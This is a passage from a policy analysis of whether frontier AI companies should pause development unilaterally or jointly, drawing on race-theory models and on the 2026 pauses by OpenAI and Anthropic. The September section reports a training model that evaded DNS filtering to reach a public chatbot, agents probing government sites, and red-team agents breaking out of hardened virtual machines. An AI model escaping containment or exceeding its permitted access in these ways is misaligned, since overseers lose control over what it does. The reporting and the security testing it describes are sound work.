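Here k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity. If a follower is 0.2 behind and cuts its safety by 0.2 to draw level, its chance of winning rises to 50%, from 45% when decisiveness is 1 and from 12% when decisiveness is 10. The temptation to cut safety is therefore much greater in the more decisive race. This usually makes more decisive races more dangerous, and a narrow gap does most damage when small leads settle the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to settle the outcome late in a race,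 when everyone knows what works. If they are right, a failed pause does less harm now than it would shortly before superintelligence.

These results don't apply neatly to the leading American companies, because the gap between them is already small. Suppose a company seven weeks ahead stops for 13 weeks and its nearest rival continues at full speed. The gap closes in week seven, and by the end the rival is six weeks ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger peaks when the two are level and then falls almost back to its old value, because the new leader can be nearly as cautious as the old one could. Anyone who thinks the company that paused was the more careful one will still count the change of leader as a loss, but the teams in the model differ only in capability.

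The gap with China is longer, so the US has more to lose by pausing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A pause that let it catch up would remove that restraint. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by the same group in which a wider gap makes the race safer when enmity is low and riskier when it is high. Whether an American pause would make China more reckless therefore depends partly on how hostile the two countries are, which can't be inferred from the length of the gap.

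*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence. It describes a game in which people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that put them at risk. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. If companies behave similarly, a leader's pause would at first relieve the pressure on its rivals. Once they had passed it, the company that paused would be the one most tempted to cut corners to catch up.

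Several assumptions make the race models pessimistic. Each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others do, so no team can slow down, see how the others respond and then decide what to do next. There is also only one prize. In the simplest versions only the winner can cause a disaster, and when Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser cause one too, both states spend less on safety. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could lead the teams to a better outcome, but their model doesn't include any. It can therefore be used to estimate the damage from a failed pause, but not to determine whether a pause would succeed.

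### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each choose any speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Before any disaster, each company's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a rate β.

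The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in one number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing is not stable, because a leader would gain from slowing down briefly even if its rival never slowed down. Between these limits, both racing and a joint slowdown are stable, and what each company does depends on what it expects the other to do.

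In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. The leader starts slightly ahead, at the edge of what is safe, and has three possible results, measured in expected profit:

| What happens | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|
| It races from the start | 0.345 |
| It slows down, and the rival slows down after drawing level | 0.370 |
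| It slows down, the rival keeps racing, and the leader resumes when the rival draws level | 0.340 |

Fudenberg and Koh report that a successful slowdown raises the leader's expected profit by about 7%, and their equations imply that a failed one lowers it by 1.5%. The leader should therefore try if it thinks the chance of success is better than about 17%, a threshold they also report. This threshold applies to a company that cares only about its own profits, and one that also cared about the public would accept a lower chance of success.

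Even when the pause works, the follower continues at full speed until it catches up, and only then slows down. A leader that expected an immediate response might wrongly conclude that its pause had failed. A real follower might behave the same way, since it gives up much less by stopping after it catches up than by stopping while it is behind.

A joint slowdown can also fail if companies reveal their progress only after a delay, because one of them can race unseen until then. At g = 0.5, four months of hidden racing gives that company a two-month lead before its rival can react. Between the two limits, companies can sustain a joint slowdown only if the reporting delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for outside evaluators who work inside the companies and can report progress before a release.

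That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. But they modeled a one-off race, where learning that a rival is close is only a reason to cut corners. When companies can respond to each other, they can use the same information to keep a slowdown going. Emery-Xu and colleagues get a mixed result even for a one-off race. In their main example, letting both states know each other's capabilities lowers the risk when decisiveness is below about 6 and raises the risk when decisiveness is higher.

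*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar argument for countries. It considers two governments that can each either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, where the loser of the race may end up subordinate to the winner. A frontrunner that is sure how to build superintelligence may well race. If nobody is sure how to build it, neither country can count on winning, and self-interest can lead both towards a moratorium.

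In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down only if safety knowledge isn't too far behind. If it is, waiting for it to catch up would take so long that the leader prefers to race and accept the risk. The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows at a fixed speed, whereas a real company could speed it up by moving staff to safety research. Faster safety progress makes racing harder to sustain. For example, if the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.8, and racing is no longer stable.

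### The dispute over stopping unilaterally

In the autumn of 2026, writers on AI safety debated the same issue without equations. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* criticizes people who want developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Mowshowitz quotes him, Alexander defines SURA as the view that stopping is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Under this definition, companies and countries that take alignment seriously should stop, and individual employees should resign even if they work on alignment. Vitalik Buterin, who defends SURA, describes it mainly as advice to employees to leave and then explain their concerns to the media and governments.

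Alexander's main objection concerns Plan C, the fallback in which the most careful companies use their lead to work on safety just before superintelligence. He doubts a global pause will happen and expects a large share of the good outcomes to come from this fallback. A call to stop appeals most to the companies and employees who take the danger seriously. If they stop and the race continues, less careful people will be running it. He also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely, so its supporters would be giving up the fallback for nothing.

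According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: alignment is nearly hopeless, at least under the fallback; racing is wrong whatever its results; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with all four, but says SURA could be a good idea even if they were all false.

Irving replies that Alexander is attacking a weak version of unilateral pausing, and that Alexander admits this deep into his own post. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research and defines for itself what that covers. It can base the definition on its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on one with everyone else. The affected staff keep their jobs and move to alignment or product work. The company offers to work with other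 companies and governments to strengthen the definition over time and adapt it to what they are doing. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training.

This plan doesn't fit Alexander's definition, because it accounts for the possibility that the race continues. It keeps the careful company's staff together and lets the company return to the front, as the fallback requires. Alexander could still object that the company would return with a shorter lead, or none.

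Mowshowitz makes a broader claim than Irving. He accepts that the fallback would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped for good, but argues that nobody is choosing between all of them stopping and none. He thinks the effect on the fallback is unclear when one more company or employee stops, and expects reasonable forms of stopping to help on balance. He also says that leaving a major laboratory while raising the alarm "obviously works". A few resignations would reduce a company's lead very little, and could make its remaining staff, its rivals and the government take the danger more seriously.

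In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander on commercial grounds. He argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he says, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predict. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which would make a pause now much less valuable. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

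The participants therefore expect quite different reactions:

| Who | Expected reaction to a pause by one leader | Effect on the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | The race may well continue without the company, and a global pause becomes less likely | Serious damage |
| Decker | Companies further back catch up, and all of them take more risks | Less money and time for precautions |
| Irving | Others may pause, and if they don't, the company resumes | Limited, because the company keeps its staff and can return |
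| Mowshowitz | Stopping raises awareness and improves the chance of a wider pause | Unclear, but probably positive for reasonable forms |
| Lifland, on an American pause | China sees that the United States is serious and may negotiate | Limited, because development resumes slowly if talks fail |

Alexander and Irving disagree less about rivals than the table suggests. Irving only needs to be confident that a leader would lose little by finding out whether anyone will follow. Decker's prediction may well be right about the companies furthest behind, such as xAI, which had the most to gain from a leader's absence. It is less convincing for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leaders have both said they want a slower race.

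### A break-even calculation

How likely would others have to be to follow? Suppose a joint pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe by b percentage points, and a solo pause that nobody joins would raise it by c points. If q is the chance that the solo pause leads to a joint one, pausing is the better choice when

q·b > (1 − q)·c

which is the same as q > c/(b + c). The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate:

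| Harm from a failed solo pause (c) | Chance needed if a joint pause gains 20 points | Chance needed if it gains 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 1 point | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| 4 points | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 12.5 points | 38.5% | 51.0% |

On Gan's pessimistic assumptions, a joint pause gains about 12 points if it lasts four months and about 18 if it lasts six. The harm of 12.5 points comes from the first table, in which a leader with high enmity towards its rival loses a quarter of its lead. So someone who believed that model would want much better odds that others would follow than someone who thought a short pause did little damage.

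The formula assumes that no joint pause would happen without the solo one. If a joint pause had a 5% chance of happening anyway, only the increase above 5% would count as a benefit. With b at 20, the required chance then rises from 4.8% to 9.5% when c is 1, and from 16.7% to 20.8% when c is 4. Alexander's claim that SURA makes a global pause less likely also matters most here. If he is right, stopping can't be justified by its effect on others, even if a failed pause does no harm.

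The option to resume reduces c, the loss if rivals don't follow. Suppose that dangerous systems are 24 months away and that having a careful company in the lead throughout is worth 4 points. A company that stops for good loses all 4. If it stops for three months and needs another three to regain its lead, it loses six of the 24 months, or 1 point if every month matters equally. The required chance that rivals follow then falls from 16.7% to 4.8%. If the final months matter most, as supporters of the fallback believe, a company that regains its lead before then loses even less.

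Moving staff to alignment reduces the net harm again. If their work during the pause lowers the risk by half a point whether or not anyone follows, c falls to 0.5 and the required chance falls to 2.4%. If the work lowers the risk by more than the lost influence raises it, c is negative, and the company should pause even if it expects nobody to follow.

However, the company may be unable to get back to the front after it resumes. If the chance of that is one in five, c becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 points, and the required chance rises to 7.4%. But if CA23 is right that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use, then both the fallback and whatever a failed pause takes away from it are worth less than Alexander supposes.

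Nobody has a good estimate of q, the chance that rivals follow, and the companies' own short pauses are almost the only direct evidence. But a short pause that the leader can realistically end if rivals don't follow needs only a low q to be worthwhile, so the objection that rivals probably won't follow isn't enough. A critic has to argue either that q is only a few per cent or that a failed pause does substantial harm.

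### Designing the pause

The terms of the pause affect both how likely others are to follow and how much the company loses if they don't. Before announcing a pause, the company would have to settle what stops, who verifies the pause, how long it lasts, what counts as following, and how work would resume.

#### What stops

A leader gives up less by stopping only its large training runs than by adopting Irving's broader halt, which also covers small-scale research. Outsiders can probably check the narrower pause more easily too, because large runs need so many chips. But postponing one run by six weeks gains only two or three days, so a rival would be right to treat it as a minor sacrifice and a less convincing one than the broader halt.

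A company that writes its own definition of a pause can start quickly, but rivals may find the pause hard to copy. Google, for example, would struggle to apply a rule that refers to Anthropic's teams. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so both sides can attribute whatever they like to it. The company could avoid this problem by publishing one simple limit for others to adopt, such as a cap on computing power for training, alongside its detailed internal rules.

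#### Who checks

A participant in the forum discussion *ai pause will likely backfire* argued that a single company's or country's announcement of a halt isn't credible without assurances, and would mainly help the least responsible developers. Rivals have good reason to suspect that a company with a stronger unreleased model is still working in private. Evaluators inside the company could confirm that the training runs had stopped and that the chips were being used for something else. They could do this without publishing how capable the company's models were, which would make a one-off race more dangerous.

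Unsupported claims can backfire. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would give up the race, but the Americans, who couldn't check his claim, sped up. By 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. A company might alarm its rivals in the same way if they couldn't verify what it said about its lead or its restraint.

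#### How long it lasts

A short deadline limits how far rivals can advance while the leader is paused, but it may expire before any of them has a reason to respond. If a follower is seven weeks behind and will stop only once it has caught up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a six-week pause ends too early even if the follower is willing to stop. A 13-week pause leaves six weeks for the follower to join after it draws level, but puts the leader six weeks behind if nobody joins.

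The company could lose less of its lead by asking rivals for a promise before it asks them to stop. It might give them four weeks to commit publicly to stopping when they catch up, and to admit evaluators who can confirm it. If none did, the company could resume in week five, still about three weeks ahead. A promise would be worth less than an actual stop, but a rival that refused to make one would have shown fairly clearly that it didn't intend to stop.

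#### What counts as following

Most real responses would fall between a full pause and nothing. A rival might postpone one run, support a law, or announce that it was "pacing" without changing much. Irving uses this ambiguity to argue against Alexander's preferred alternative, in which companies promise to pause if others do. Keeping that promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will react, which companies rarely do, so it may not be an easier request than asking a company to pause alone. If two companies each promise to pause when the other does, both can carry on indefinitely while waiting for a clearer signal.

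Under Irving's plan, the company still has to decide whether others have followed, but it stays paused while it hesitates, whereas a company that had only promised to pause if others did would keep racing. Investors and customers will press the paused company to conclude that nobody has followed, so it should write the test in advance and let someone else apply it. The test might require at least one of the company's two nearest rivals to let the same evaluators confirm an equivalent halt. It could also count government action, such as a legal waiting period that covers every American developer, since the purpose is to slow the others down by whatever means.

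The test of whether others have followed should leave out developers whose response makes little difference. In June, xAI was at least eight months behind. If Anthropic insisted that xAI also stop at once, xAI's refusal alone would end a pause that OpenAI and Google had joined.

#### How to resume

A believable promise to resume also makes rivals more likely to follow. In one arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, both companies go slowly until either speeds up, and then both race permanently. A rival that wants the market to itself gains much less from a leader that will be back in three months than from one that stops for good. For the promise to be believable, the leader has to keep its chips, its data and most of its capability researchers, which is another advantage of moving staff to alignment instead of dismissing them.

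People disagree about how easily AI development would restart after a pause. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that it would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on the momentum of investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress. Both are writing about AI as a whole, but a single company could fail to recover even while the industry boomed, if its investors moved their money to a rival. It would therefore be safer for the company to raise the money for the restart before announcing the pause.

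Leicht thinks that halting and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder. That is fair if the pause achieves nothing, but the calculation above shows why a company might reasonably take the chance. The harder problem may be explaining the decision to resume. The company will have to start training a model it has just warned could be catastrophic, and many people will conclude that the warning was false or that the company doesn't care. Either conclusion would make its next pause less persuasive. It could limit the damage by stating from the start that it would resume only because others had refused to stop, and by fixing the safety standards for the restart before it fell behind and was tempted to lower them.

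## What happened when companies held back

Past pauses offer some evidence on the chance that rivals follow and the loss if they don't, which are the two parts of the break-even calculation. Developers have held models back since 2019, but until 2026 they mostly delayed releases and kept training.

### Before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy, which they estimated took about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's nine-month hold therefore kept such a model from the public for about six months, as the delay formula predicts when a hold lasts longer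 than the lag. OpenAI did not visibly fall behind, because it never stopped its research, and it led again with GPT-3 in 2020.

Anthropic gave up more with its first Claude model, delaying the release by roughly six months, according to Dario Amodei in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from early 2025. He said the company wasn't sure how safe the model was, or that it wanted to be the one to "kick off a race". OpenAI then started the race with ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, so without the delay it might have done so in mid-September 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT. That is roughly the time the delay gained, though the true figure may have been less. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because its executives had heard that Anthropic was working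 on a chatbot.

Amodei said the delay had "real commercial consequences", and ChatGPT's early hold on the consumer market supports his claim. But Anthropic later built a very large business by selling mainly to companies. Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a Chinese-language profile of the company, reports that business contracts bring in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. It also reports that annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $60 billion by September 2026.

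In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter that asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory observed the pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this to correct a claim in an early draft of the letter, not to agree to the pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI. Because the letter asked all laboratories to stop together, its failure is weak evidence of how rivals would have responded to a company that paused first.

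### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The clear cases of companies stopping work in 2026 are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Right after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each workload separately before letting it resume.

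On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company had used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold, along with many other workloads that did not yet meet the new standard. Smaller training runs and sales to customers continued.

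Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its announcement gives the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for urgency. The other reason was Astra, for which the Preparedness Framework's rule on Critical models became relevant. That earlier promise therefore seems to have had some effect.

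Anthropic did not join in. It said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but neither was stopping.

The hold delayed Astra only briefly. By September 11, OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra, and heavy use had strained the company's computing capacity so much that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

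Siegler noted in August that cynics suspected companies were holding back because they lacked computing capacity, wanted to rein in spending before a stock-market listing, or were trying to shut out competitors. A company short of chips does give up less by pausing a training run, but a shortage can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's new monitoring takes a good deal of extra computing power. Siegler acknowledged that the laboratories may simply dislike what they are seeing at the frontier.

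### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The next stop came after an OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot during training on September 20. The model was practising web searches and was meant to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

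OpenAI stopped the affected run and only later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Training resumed on October 1.

Most accounts put OpenAI's pause at 11 days, counting from the incident. The wider halt may have lasted only about six. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision hours after a September 25 company disclosure about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it expected to need to "hit pause" again. It could not count on the federal government to make its rivals do the same, since President Trump told reporters that week that the United States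 would not be "putting on brakes".

The pause produced results quickly. OpenAI had its own agents attack the training environment, instructing them to escape from isolation, reach forbidden services and contact agents that should have been inaccessible. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents that broke out of hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. The company fixed the flaws it found and moved all reinforcement learning of frontier models to an offline environment. During the pause, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

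Even a pause of a week or two can be worthwhile when the developer has a specific fault to find and a way to test the fix. It is much less clear that OpenAI could have made comparable progress on alignment in that time. OpenAI accepted that future models might find weaknesses its tests had missed.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In November, Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. The aim was to improve alignment and the security of the company's weights, and he promised a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

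Anthropic kept its existing models on sale. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees were moving from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models) to safety projects. This is close to the reassignment Irving recommends, but Anthropic did not halt all capability research. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up tightly restricted computing clusters.

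Anthropic seems to have given up much less than six weeks of progress by postponing the run. The AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is most of a seven-week lead. Reassigning staff may be the larger sacrifice, especially if it continues after January.

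The experimental 14-day waiting period is harder to judge, and it had no track record by early December. Lotz reports that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier", so its effect will depend on which models Anthropic counts and how strictly it separates capability research from other work. The evaluators who now work inside the company would be well placed to check both.

### Looking for signs of a cost

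If every kind of work had stopped, each of the 2026 measures would have cost the company the progress it normally makes in that time. The following table compares those losses with a seven-week lead and with the frontier's usual gain of 14 points a year on Epoch's index:

| Measure | Length | Share of a seven-week lead | Progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | 29% | 0.5 points |
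| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 22% | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | At least 6 weeks | 86% | At least 1.6 points |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 2 weeks for each model | 29% | 0.5 points |

The real losses were probably smaller because much of the work continued, although restarting can take extra time and waiting periods add up over successive models. Even if progress was twice as fast as usual, as METR estimated for Anthropic, OpenAI's two pauses together would have set it back by less than two points. By comparison, Epoch's margin of error for a single leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 12 points wide.

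Rankings therefore can't show whether OpenAI lost ground. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in late October and its successor was in the top two in November, so OpenAI didn't collapse, but it could still have lost several weeks. Any damage would also take time to appear, because the pauses interrupted work on future models and Astra was already well advanced when the August measures began.

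The companies say holding back had a real cost. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, Altman said that shifting the company's focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are in the best position to know how much they gave up, but they have a reason to exaggerate, because restraint looks more sincere when it requires sacrifice.

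Investors were untroubled by Anthropic's announcement. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors would hardly have bid the price up so far if they had expected Anthropic to lose its place at the front, though other news may have contributed to the rise, and it doesn't mean that they welcomed the delay. They may have concluded, like the AI Futures Project, that the delay was too small to matter much, in which case the rise is little evidence of how they would react to a longer one.

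### What Anthropic says it has given up

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The 2022 delay is the best example, because the company gave up about six months and a competitor took the market. Anthropic also passed up sales when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, though nobody outside the company can say how many.

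Anthropic asked the Pentagon for a written promise that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to list the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic did not back down and lost a $200 million contract, Huxiu reports. The contract was worth about 2% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and about a third of 1% by September. The listing could have cost far more, so the refusal took some courage. But the dispute was over how a customer used Anthropic's models and did nothing to slow their development, so it is poor evidence that the company would accept falling behind.

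Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partially supports Amodei's claim. He finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances occasionally force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with bold stands but also finds some of its conduct "deeply disappointing". According to Huxiu, its critics go further and accuse it of using safety as a pretext for squeezing out competitors.

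Restraint can also have benefits that offset its drawbacks, including in recruiting. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice after a few candidates gave them that reason. Huxiu reports that 44 people have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and only nine the other way, and that Anthropic lost just two people when Meta was offering enormous salaries. These numbers don't separate the effect of safety from that of pay, prospects or pleasant colleagues, but they are evidence against the fear that a company known for caution must lose its best researchers, at least while it remains at the front.

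Amodei also concedes in a footnote that a company can influence others to adopt better practices without leading the field, though less strongly. This weakens the argument that a developer loses its influence when it stops. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so some of the commercial lead Anthropic gave up may have been worth losing for that reason alone.

### Whether anyone followed

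A joint slowdown by the leaders looked possible on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him within hours. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right. Eight days later OpenAI began to stop work because a model had got past its controls, not because Amodei had persuaded it. Anthropic meanwhile kept preparing for its stock-market listing.

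None of OpenAI's pauses gave rivals much chance to respond. The company apparently disclosed the August pause only after it had ended, and the September halt ended within a week of becoming public. Both times, OpenAI was also repairing its own systems, so a competitor could reasonably say, as Anthropic did in August, that it did not have the same problem. The lack of imitators therefore doesn't show that rivals would ignore a longer pause if the company asked them to join.

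The 2026 pauses show that OpenAI will stop valuable work when it finds a serious fault, and that Anthropic will postpone a major training run even when it has not found one. But none of these cases shows that a company would stay paused while others overtook it. The 2026 pauses were all shorter than the nearest American rival's seven-week lag and China's six-month lag, so neither company has yet had to choose between staying paused and losing its place.

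Anthropic's delay comes closest to testing whether rivals will follow, because it was still in force when the company announced it and Anthropic wants others to do the same. On the day of the announcement, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, which echoed Amodei's concerns but did not match his delay. A rival that wanted to join would have about a month before January. Amodei made any extension depend on Anthropic's own progress on safety, so competitors have no assurance that Anthropic would stay paused longer if they stopped too.

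## Slowing down together: the leading companies

When OpenAI and Anthropic separately held back in 2026, each risked losing its place to the other. Companies that slow down together only have to worry about developers outside the group. They can stop for about as long as their joint lead over the closest of those developers without being overtaken.

### How the time grows with the group

The lags measured earlier give very different amounts of time, depending on who takes part:

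| Who slows down | First developer outside the group | Time before it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI alone | The other one | About 7 weeks |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Google | Probably weeks |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Meta | About 4 months |
| Those three and Meta | The best Chinese developer | About 6 months |
| Those four and xAI | The best Chinese developer | About 6 months |

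When another company joins the slowdown, the group gains time only if that company was its closest outside rival. The gain is that company's lead over the next closest one. Google's participation matters most at present, because its Gemini 4 Argon was close behind both leaders in October. On the June scores, xAI's participation would add no time, because the best Chinese developers were already ahead of it. The other members would still want xAI to join, because otherwise their researchers and investors could move to a large American company still developing at full speed.

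These values change with each major release. In mid-June, Google's best model scored about the same as models Anthropic and OpenAI had released in early February, so the two leaders could have paused for about four months without Google taking part. By October, such a pause could have lasted less than half as long. A group that planned a pause months in advance would have to check just before starting which company outside the group was closest behind.

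A joint pause also leaves outsiders with fewer leaders to learn from than a solo pause does. Suppose three companies stop for good 12 months short of a dangerous system, and Meta, four months behind, loses a fifth of its speed once it catches up and has nobody to learn from. By the delay formula used earlier, the three companies gain seven months, instead of the four they would gain if Meta kept its speed.

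The members also have to decide whether to stop on the same date or at the same level of capability. If they stop on the same date, their ranking stays the same, so a company seven weeks behind would remain behind for the whole pause. If they choose a common level, the leader stops first and the others continue until they reach it. The leader gives up its advantage over its partners, but the group's lead over Meta is the same either way. A common level is probably easier to agree on, since no member has to accept staying behind the others.

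### The proposals of 2026

The employees' letter of July 28 had the broadest support and the least detail. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. If these four companies acted together, their nearest rival would be Chinese. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

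They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to pause later. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Amodei's September plan is more concrete. Its first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of its training methods and finished models. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies and has since begun working with such evaluators.

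In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step would use their joint lead. In the third, democratic and authoritarian governments would try to coordinate. Amodei does not insist on this order and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

In November Amodei developed the plan into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of an earlier essay, he modelled such rules on aviation safety and wanted mandatory tests for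 models above a threshold of computing power. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the most important signatories and the weakest terms. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump signed it on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It calls for four layers of control at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

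1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
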